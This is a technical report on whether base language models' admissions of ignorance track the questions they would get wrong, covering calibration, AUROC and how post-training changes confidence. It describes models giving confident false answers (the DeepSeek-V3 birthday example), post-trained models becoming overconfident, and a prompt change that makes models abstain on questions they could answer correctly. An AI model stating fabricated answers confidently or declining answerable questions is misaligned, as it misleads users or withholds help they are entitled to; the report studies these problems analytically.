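# Do base language models say "I don't know" about the questions they would get wrong?

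## Base models, post-training and two ways a model can show uncertainty

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they also produce false answers that read as fluently as the true ones. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations. Models would do less harm if they replied "I don't know" to the questions they would otherwise get wrong, but it is not obvious whether they do this, or when in training they start.

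Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A model can show uncertainty about a question like this in its probabilities or in its wording. At the point where the date begins, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Kalai and colleagues did not report those probabilities, but the model gave three different dates in three attempts, which suggests that no single date had a high probability. Each reply was still a plain date with no sign of doubt, so a model's wording can fail to show uncertainty that is present in its probabilities.

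### Continuing a document and answering a question

The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the network over trillions of tokens of text, have it predict each next token, and adjust its parameters to make the token that actually followed more probable. After the words "The study found that", for example, a model might assign a probability of 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", with the remainder spread over thousands of other tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). A program produces a passage by picking one token from this distribution, adding it to the text and running the network again.

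How the program picks matters a good deal here. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, usually after a setting called temperature, written $\tau$, has sharpened or flattened the distribution:

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose that after some question the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the first token of one answer, 0.3 to the first token of another answer and 0.1 to the "I" that begins "I don't know". Greedy decoding never produces "I don't know". Sampling produces it one time in ten at temperature 1, about one time in fifty at temperature 0.5 and nearly one time in five at temperature 2. The network is the same in all four cases, so a count of "I don't know" responses means little without the decoding settings.

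A base model is a model that has had only pretraining. It continues text, and an answer is only one way to continue a question. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on training language models, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" and then a question about Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. The model may well be able to produce the answer "Paris", but to see it, a researcher has to write a prompt that an answer would naturally continue, such as a list of questions with their answers filled in.

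A base model's first-person statements can also reflect ordinary English usage, even when the model seems to be describing itself. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) measured how OLMo 2 1B, a small model with public training data, completes the sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have ...". Before post-training, the model gave "access" a probability of 0.96 and "feelings" 0.0013, roughly what one would expect from the way English speakers talk about things they lack. An "I don't know" from a base model could likewise be a phrase that often follows questions in the training text, written by people who did not know, with no connection to what the model itself would get right.

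Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually has three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example conversations in which an instruction gets a good response.
- Preference optimisation shifts probability towards responses that people, or a model standing in for them, preferred to an alternative. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with a separate reward model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) without one.
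- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt tasks that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer, and makes the successful attempts more probable.

Tülu 3, a family of open models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, went through these stages in this order, and its developers released the model after each one. *AbstentionBench* (2025) used those releases to track how abstention changes from stage to stage. All three stages alter the probabilities, so a measurement on an assistant can't be taken as a measurement on its base model, even when the two share a family name.

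### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should be correct, and the same match should hold at every other level. This is called token-level calibration when the probabilities are those of the answer's own tokens.

It is hard to choose which probability to use for an open question, because one answer can have several wordings. "Washington", "George Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the probability is divided between them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic that worked mostly with base models. They labelled the possible answers with letters and measured the probability the model gave each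 letter. Their largest models were well calibrated in that format.

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Few predictions share exactly the same probability, so the researcher sorts all $n$ predictions into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the formula:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

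Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average probability. Say a model answers 100 questions, 50 with a probability of 0.9 and 50 with 0.5. In the first group 42 answers are correct, so the accuracy is 0.84 and differs from the probability by 0.06. In the second group 29 are correct, so the accuracy is 0.58 and the difference is 0.08. Each group holds half of the questions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.07, compared with 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

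The choice of bins affects ECE. *Understanding Model Calibration* divides the probability scale into bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with the same number of predictions in each. Small differences in ECE between two papers may therefore come from the binning rather than the models' calibration.

There are reasons to expect a base model to be well calibrated. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the pretraining objective pushes models towards good calibration, and GPT-4, a familiar example, was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But good calibration doesn't imply that a base model can already identify which questions it will get wrong.

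A model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to every answer and gets 70% of them right has an ECE of 0, because all its predictions fall into one bin and the gap in that bin is zero. But the probability is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make this point with 60% instead of 70% in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, and call the ability the model lacks discrimination.

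The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains it without the curve: pick one correct answer and one incorrect answer at random, and AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher score. With ties counted as half, and with $s^{+}$ and $s^{-}$ for the scores of the correct and the incorrect answer,

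$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

An AUROC of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model that always gives 0.7 ties every correct answer with every incorrect one, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

A second model also answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. It gives a confidence of 0.85 on 80 questions and gets 68 of them right, and 0.10 on the other 20 and gets 2 of them right, so its ECE is also 0. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 1,224 pairs and ties in 852. With each tie counted as half, the AUROC is 0.79. The two models have the same accuracy and ECE, but only the second has any basis for choosing which questions to decline.

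A model can also separate correct from incorrect answers perfectly without being well calibrated. If it gives 0.99 confidence to every correct answer and 0.98 to every incorrect one, it has an AUROC of 1 but is extremely overconfident about its mistakes. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) illustrates both cases with a pair of answers and concludes that neither property implies the other.

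Real models are closer to the second model than to the first. Yona and colleagues collected published AUROC values for factual questions and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% by declining the least confident answers meant losing 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. The published values include results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, which are both post-trained, so they are at best a rough guide to base models, but they suggest that we shouldn't expect any model to separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly.

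### Declining, and declining the right questions

Everything so far concerns probabilities, which a user normally never sees. The words need definitions of their own.

Abstention is any reply that gives no definite answer. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists several kinds, including refusing to help, disputing the question, laying out several views without choosing, and declining for lack of knowledge. The last of these is an admission of ignorance, a reply that says in words that the answer is not known, such as "I don't know" or a chosen "Unknown" option. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each made up an expansion. Asking for more context would have been a sensible abstention, but not an admission of ignorance.

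To find out whether a model declined the questions it would have got wrong, a researcher needs its forced answers, which are the answers it gives when it isn't allowed or able to abstain. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) obtained forced answers from twelve open, post-trained models with a prompt that told them never to abstain.

Admissions of ignorance track errors if forced answers are wrong more often on the declined questions than on the rest:

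$$P(\text{forced answer wrong} \mid \text{declined}) > P(\text{forced answer wrong} \mid \text{not declined})$$

The two models described earlier are each right on 70 questions out of 100. If the second model declines the 20 questions on which its probability was 0.10, 18 of the answers it would give to them if forced are wrong (90%), compared with 12 of its answers to the other 80 (15%), so its admissions track its errors closely. If the first model declines 20 questions at random, about 6 of its forced answers are wrong (30%), as are about 24 of its answers to the other 80 (also 30%), so its admissions don't track its errors at all. Both models have the same coverage, the share of questions a model answers, at 80%. A user who saw only how often each one replied "I don't know" could not tell which model's admissions track its errors.

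The second model in this example won't necessarily say "I don't know" when its answers have low probability. Its probabilities could separate right answers from wrong ones quite well, while it says "I don't know" to questions that merely sound difficult.

A small change to the prompt can also make a model abstain far more often without changing its knowledge. Moon gave the twelve models a rule under which answering was worthwhile only if the answer was more than 75% likely to be correct. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. When forced to answer, the same models had been right on 35% to 61% of questions, so they must have declined many questions they would have answered correctly.

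### Why it matters what the base model does

This report examines whether a base model's "I don't know" answers already come in response to the questions it would otherwise get wrong, and how post-training changes those answers.

If base models already say "I don't know" about the questions they would get wrong, post-training only has to make that reply available and common enough. A modest set of examples in the right format might be enough, because the phrase is already linked to the model's errors. If a base model produces the phrase without that link, developers have to find out which questions this particular model gets wrong and train it to decline those. Training it to say "I don't know" to questions chosen without regard to its errors would teach it to decline more often, or to decline questions of a certain style, rather than to recognize the questions it would get wrong.

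The starting model matters more in reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen replies that the model already produces occasionally. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that rarely abstained before reinforcement learning, so its developers first added abstentions to the supervised fine-tuning data to give the later stage something to reinforce. Post-training can also do harm. If a scoring rule gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know", and training on that rule could weaken whatever link the base model had between its uncertainty and its errors.

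Direct evidence about base models is scarce. Wen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024 and found no research on abstention at the pretraining stage. Most tests since then, including Moon's, have used post-trained models. When an assistant declines questions it would get wrong, we can't tell from its replies whether it learned to do this in pretraining or in fine-tuning.

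## What token-probability studies measured, before and after post-training

Researchers have rarely tested when base models say "I don't know", but have measured their probabilities many times. Most of these studies found that base models are well calibrated and that post-training makes them overconfident. Calibration matters for admissions of ignorance because a model with no usable signal about its own errors could decline the questions it would get wrong only by luck. How much these findings matter depends on what the researchers scored.

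### Reading a probability off a lettered question

Most of the studies used multiple-choice questions with lettered answers. Kadavath and colleagues give the example "Who was the first president of the United States?", with Barack Obama as (A), George Washington as (B) and Michael Jackson as (C). The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the researcher looks up the probability the model gives each letter at that point, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

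The prompt often starts with a few solved questions of the same kind, so that a base model will continue with a letter. Researchers call this a few-shot prompt, and they call a prompt without examples a zero-shot prompt.

Some of the probability still goes to tokens that aren't letters. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, remove it by dividing each letter's probability by the total for all four letters:

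$$\hat{p}_j(x) = \frac{\pi(j \mid x)}{\sum_{j' \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \pi(j' \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(j \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives letter $j$ after question $x$. Suppose a model gives 0.05 to A, 0.60 to B, 0.10 to C, 0.05 to D and 0.20 to everything else. Dividing by the four letters' total of 0.80 raises B to 0.75. B would still have 0.75 if most of the other 0.20 were on the "I" of "I don't know", so this calculation ignores any probability the model put on declining.

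The researcher then sorts the predictions into bins and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin. Some studies count only the most probable letter for each question, and others count every letter. Kadavath and colleagues drew their calibration curves from every letter but computed ECE from only the most probable one, which they note gives a larger error. Because ECE depends on this choice and on the choice of bins, it is safest to compare values within one paper.

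### Base models choosing between listed answers

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens. They took questions from BIG Bench, a large collaborative collection of tests; MMLU, which covers 57 subjects with four options per question; and three smaller sets. The largest models were well calibrated on all of these, even on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

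Calibration improved with model size and few-shot examples, and was worse when the model had to write out the whole answer instead of a letter. Accuracy and calibration had no noticeable correlation across the BIG Bench tasks. A model could do badly on a task and still give its answers suitably low probabilities.

They then replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above", which undid much of this. The question about the first president now offered Obama, Washington and "none of the above". Washington is still correct there, but on questions where the last option had been right, "none of the above" became the right answer. On MMLU, accuracy dropped sharply and calibration got worse, especially for the new option itself. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it too rarely, and giving the model 5 or 20 solved examples didn't fix this.

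Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model choosing between concrete options only has to compare them, but to choose "none of the above" it has to judge that each of the others is false. Alternatively, the model may have learned from exams in its pretraining data that "none of the above" is usually wrong, though 20 solved examples should correct that habit, because they show how often the option is right in this test.

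"None of the above" means that the other options are wrong. A model could have good grounds for choosing it, so it is not an admission of ignorance. It is still the closest thing in these experiments to turning down all the answers on offer. The models' good calibration on named answers did not extend to this option, which, like "I don't know", names no answer.

### Judging a proposed answer, or the question alone

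Kadavath and colleagues had more success when they asked about one answer at a time. They showed the model a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The largest model was well calibrated on correct answers and randomly chosen wrong ones from BIG Bench, except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

P(True) applies the same format to an answer the model has just produced. This is harder because a model tends to rate its own answers as plausible. Without examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, but with 20 solved examples it was reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, which suggests that the model could already rank its right answers above its wrong ones to some extent, and that the examples corrected the scale of its probabilities. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct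 much more often than the model's answers overall.

P(IK) is the closest of these measures to the decision to decline, since the model gives it before answering. The researchers first asked the model, "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and had it reply with a percentage. In early experiments, few-shot examples gave no large benefit on new tasks, so the researchers added a value head, an extra output that gives a single number, and trained it together with the rest of the model. Because the model was fine-tuned, its P(IK) scores show what a base model can learn to do rather than what it does on its own.

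To make the training data, they sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1. If 20 were correct, the question went into the data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The table gives the AUROC of the largest model on five tasks, first after training on trivia questions alone and then after training on the first four tasks.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
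|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (school maths, in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

On trivia, P(IK) was also very well calibrated. On tasks outside its training data, it was often poorly calibrated, mostly because its scores were too low. On LAMBADA, the model trained only on trivia gave low scores to nearly everything. It ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its scores were far from the true success rates.

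A high AUROC could also mean that the model has learned which questions are hard for everyone, rather than which ones it will get wrong itself. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had seen different pretraining data. On trivia questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model's score reflected its own knowledge, but the difference was only about six percentage points, so much of what P(IK) measures may be general difficulty.

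### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known comparison of a model before and after post-training is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Both plots group the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to options A, B, C and D on the same subset of MMLU, and show how often the options in each group were correct. Before post-training, the points lie almost exactly on the diagonal that marks perfect calibration, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.007. After post-training, the points are well away from the diagonal, and the ECE is 0.074.

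In OpenAI's tests on professional and academic exams, the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 did about equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions. The two models differed in how much probability they put on their answers.

OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 cover only the probabilities the model gave to the four answer letters, and it had no option to decline. If it gave each letter a probability of 0.25, it would count as perfectly calibrated as long as each was right a quarter of the time. The plots would look the same whether or not the base model would have said "I don't know" if given the chance. OpenAI's description of the base model as "highly calibrated" therefore applies only to its multiple-choice answers, and doesn't show whether it would admit ignorance.

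A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar change in a model they trained with RLHF from their own base models. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. If a model gives one option a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01, a temperature of 2.5 changes the 0.97 to about 0.68 and each 0.01 to about 0.11. The options stay in the same order, so the model's choice doesn't change.

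The same temperature worked on all three tests, which suggests that RLHF had mostly pushed the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without scrambling them. The researchers warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair. The adjustment is also of limited use to someone reading the replies, because under greedy decoding it doesn't change the model's answers, including the confident wrong ones.

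### Calibration over meanings

Lettered questions are unlike most of what people ask a chatbot. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a study from Apple, tested whether base models are also calibrated when they write their own answers. They sampled 50 replies to each question at temperature 1 and grouped the replies that meant the same thing. If 35 of the 50 replies say Paris in one wording or another, 10 say Rome and 5 say Berlin, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 0.7. In general, the probability of meaning $k$ is the total probability of all the replies that express it:

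$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z \,:\, B_x(z) = k} p(z \mid x)$$

Here $z$ is a possible reply to question $x$, and $B_x(z)$ is the meaning of that reply. The model's confidence is the largest $\pi_x(k)$. The model is calibrated over meanings if, for instance, 70% of its answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct.

Nothing in pretraining asks for this directly, since the model only learns to predict tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it with an argument about the training loss, the quantity that pretraining minimises. Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its top meaning a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. It could multiply the probability of every reply with that meaning by about 0.86, which would bring the total for that meaning down to 0.6, and scale up the other replies to fill the remaining 0.4. The part of the loss that depends on this total would fall from

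$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

to

$$-0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.673.$$

The researchers proved that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume, with only partial theoretical support, that pretraining has already made any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. If so, a base model should be calibrated wherever the adjustment is easy to learn.

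They argue that it is easy when the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how its replies will be spread over meanings. In effect, the model only has to predict that about 70% of its replies would say Paris, which it can do without knowing the correct answer.

This leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Calibration may fail after reinforcement learning or DPO, because these methods minimise a different loss. It may also fail with chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because it often can't predict its final answer until it has done so.

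Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two maths datasets and two factual ones, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. They found no improvement in calibration with model size, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had found one on questions with lettered answer options.

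Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. To see which stage was responsible, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but the comparison covers only one model family.

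Base models became underconfident on maths when they used chain of thought. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the 50 samples was much lower than its accuracy. As a further check, the researchers trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted the distribution well, the model tended to be well calibrated, as the theory predicts.

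This is the strongest evidence so far that base models have usable information about what they don't know. A model that is calibrated on questions it mostly gets wrong must have low confidence on most of them, so its replies must be spread over many different answers. But detecting that spread takes 50 samples and a second model to group them.

### Sharpened probabilities and lost ranking

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that post-training also damages calibration in newer models. It compared the base and post-trained versions of six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on MMLU. With the same plain prompt, the average ECE was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the post-trained ones. Adding the chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the assistant's, raised the post-trained average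 to 0.22, so most of the increase came from post-training itself. The effect varied widely across models. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. It found that the base model was already well calibrated on individual paraphrases, while the chat model's answers depended more on how the question was phrased.

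Xiao and colleagues trace the overconfidence to what they call preference collapse. If people prefer one reply to another 70% of the time, a model trained on their choices may favour that reply almost always. On multiple-choice questions, the same tendency makes the model put nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is right. The preference-trained models they tested had ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20, and further fine-tuning on questions with known answers reduced these to 0.02 to 0.07. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that the problem persists because developers optimise for accuracy and generally don't measure calibration.

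When a model has to admit ignorance, overconfidence matters less than whether the model still assigns higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. A model that is overconfident on every question can still decline the questions where it is least confident.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured both calibration and ranking. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct three kinds of further training on the same data: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They tested each version on seven sets of questions. For classification and multiple-choice tasks, they used the probability of the chosen label. For maths and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The table shows the averages.

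| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so these results don't show what happens to a base model. They do show that calibration and ranking can change separately. GRPO left the ranking almost unchanged. DPO reduced the average ECE but made the ranking slightly worse. The two measures diverged much more on GSM8K, where ECE improved from 0.069 to 0.047 while AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. A developer who tracked only ECE would have wrongly concluded that the model had become better at recognising its mistakes in maths.

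Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO make confidence less reliable. Their averages support a milder claim, since both methods lowered the ECE compared with the starting model. The researchers attribute the drop to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays too high.

Sharpened probabilities make confidence thresholds less useful, even when the ranking is good. Xie and colleagues had the model look up a trivia question whenever its confidence was below a chosen threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from under 2% to 84%. A developer could therefore control much more finely what share of questions the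 fine-tuned model declined.

Reinforcement learning may also change when the useful information appears. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems. One used supervised fine-tuning, one reinforcement learning, and one on-policy distillation, in which a larger model gives token-by-token guidance on the smaller model's own attempts. The study measured each model's confidence before, during and after its reasoning by how concentrated its probability was on a few possible next tokens.

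The original model's confidence before any reasoning had an average AUROC of 0.594 for predicting which problems it would solve. Distillation raised this to 0.644, supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 0.526, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.320. A value below 0.5 means that, after reinforcement learning, the model was typically more confident before problems it failed than before those it solved. Its confidence still carried information, since reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.680, higher than for any of the other versions. But if the model had declined problems when its initial confidence was low, it would have tended to decline the ones it was more likely to solve.

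The researchers also measured confidence after the reasoning. They sampled many solutions to each problem and took a vote among the most confident 10%. For the reinforcement learning model, this raised average accuracy to 62.8%, from 57.4% with an ordinary vote. For the supervised and distilled models, it lowered accuracy. So reinforcement learning seems to have made confidence misleading at the start of the reasoning but useful after it.

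This could matter for "I don't know", because a model that declines without reasoning first can rely only on its initial confidence. The evidence is limited because all four models were post-trained, all the problems were in maths, and the measure of initial confidence reflects how predictable the first word of the reply is, which may have little to do with how hard the problem is.

### Confidence in probabilities and in words

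All the results so far come from probabilities that a researcher extracted from the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had the same models state their confidence, either as a percentage or by choosing a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows each method's average ECE over the six models.

| How the researchers obtained the confidence | Base models | Post-trained models with chat template |
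|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Percentage stated by the model | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Phrase chosen by the model | 0.34 | 0.50 |

For the last three methods, the researchers asked about all four options of each question, so three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong. A model that always said "50%" would have an ECE of 0.25. The base models' stated percentages had a higher ECE than that, although P(True), which was measured on the same answers, was fairly well calibrated. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, since base models aren't trained to follow instructions. Even so, the base models' probabilities contained much better information than what they wrote.

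These studies show that base models' probabilities help identify which answers are likely to be wrong, and that preference training and reinforcement learning often make those probabilities too extreme, with mixed effects on the ranking. But a stated percentage is not an admission of ignorance, and none of these experiments tested whether a base model says "I don't know" to the questions it would get wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues' scheme would treat "I don't know" as another meaning, and always an incorrect one, because every question has a factual answer. A base model could do well on all of these tests and still say "I don't know" to the wrong questions, because calibration over answers doesn't determine when the model declines to give one.

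## Why calibrated probabilities do not make "I don't know" track errors

A base model learns when to write "I don't know" from how often the phrase follows similar text in its training data. People wrote the phrase there when they themselves didn't know the answer, so a model can predict it perfectly and still produce it mostly on questions the model would have answered correctly.

### Whose ignorance the phrase reflects

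Kalai and colleagues build the first step of this argument into their mathematical model of pretraining. Each question $c$ has a fixed probability $\alpha_c$ that the training text answers it, and otherwise the text has "I don't know" (IDK):

$$p(\text{IDK} \mid c) = 1 - \alpha_c$$

A base model that matches its training text gives the phrase this same probability. The formula has no term for the model's own error rate. Kalai and colleagues use the definition to study errors but don't examine whether admissions of ignorance track those errors. The conclusion that calibration doesn't make them track errors is therefore an inference from their definition, not one of their results.

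Authors differ in what they know and in how readily they admit ignorance, so it helps to split the probability by kind of author. An Alignment Forum post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, uses a sum of this form for things that an imitated person knows and the imitating model can't see. With kinds of author $a$ in their place, it becomes

$$P(\text{IDK} \mid q) = \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,P(\text{IDK} \mid q, a)$$

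Here $P(a \mid q)$ is the probability that an author of kind $a$ is replying to question $q$. Suppose that on a hobby forum 20% of replies come from casual readers, who admit ignorance 80% of the time, and 80% come from enthusiasts, who do so 5% of the time. The overall probability that a reply admits ignorance is then 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives a reason to think of base models this way. Its example is a hypothetical encyclopedia written by several types of author with different beliefs, with one author per article. To predict how an article continues, a model has to infer from its opening which type of author wrote it.

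The Alignment Forum post is about behaviour cloning, which means training a model to imitate demonstrations. If the model knows less than the demonstrator, it will still ask for information only as often as the demonstrator did, which is too rarely. In effect, it guesses the missing fact and carries on as confidently as someone who knew it. If the model knows more, it asks when it doesn't need to. The same reasoning applies to saying "I don't know".

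The post calls this miscalibration, although most studies find base models well calibrated. Both can be true, because those studies evaluated the probabilities that models assign to answers, while the post is about whether a model's behaviour matches its ability to answer correctly.

### An example with two kinds of question

Suppose a researcher asks a base model 1,000 questions of type A and 1,000 of type B, and samples one reply to each at temperature 1. The numbers are invented.

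| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Where such questions appear in the training text | Forums | Reference pages |
| Replies in the text that admit ignorance | 20% | 0.1% |
| Model's forced answers that are correct | 90% | 10% |
| Model's admissions of ignorance | 200 | 1 |
| Wrong forced answers on the declined questions | 20 | about 1 |
| Wrong forced answers on the other questions | 80 | about 899 |

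The table assumes that, within each type, the model is equally likely to decline the questions it would get right and those it would get wrong. When forced to answer, the model is wrong on about 10% of the 201 questions it declined and 54% of the other 1,799. Overall, then, it says "I don't know" more often on questions it would get right than on questions it would get wrong, which is the opposite of tracking errors.

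The model is still perfectly calibrated. It gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.2 on type A, where the phrase follows 20% of the time, and 0.001 on type B, where it follows 0.1% of the time. Excluding "I don't know", its most probable answer has a probability of 0.9 on type A and 0.1 on type B, which matches its accuracy on each type. The probability of that answer ranks right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. The probability of "I don't know" ranks wrong answers above right ones with an AUROC of 0.10, far worse than guessing.

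Pretraining also works against a model that tries to do better. Suppose the model gave "I don't know" a probability of 0.9 on type B, because it would be wrong on 90% of those questions. Reference pages nearly always give an answer, so the part of the training loss that depends on this probability would rise from

$$-0.001 \ln 0.001 - 0.999 \ln 0.999 \approx 0.008$$

to

$$-0.001 \ln 0.9 - 0.999 \ln 0.1 \approx 2.30.$$

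Further pretraining would push the probability back down to 0.001, even if the model learned nothing more about the answers.

This shows only that calibration doesn't guarantee that "I don't know" tracks errors. With different numbers, an equally well-calibrated model could say "I don't know" mostly to questions it would get wrong, so experiments are needed to find out whether real base models do.

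### Why a calibrated base model makes errors at all

One might expect a model trained only on true statements to make only true statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that it generally won't. They compare writing a valid reply with an easier task, which is to say whether a given reply is valid. The test for this second task is an equal mix of valid replies from the training distribution and random errors. A base model can take the test if a researcher counts a reply as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Without prompts, the result is

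$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The left side is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the model's error rate on the "is it valid?" test. $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ count the possible valid and erroneous replies, and $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be small after pretraining, based on a rescaling argument like that of Nakkiran and colleagues. A calibrated model that can't tell true statements from false ones in some area must make errors there.

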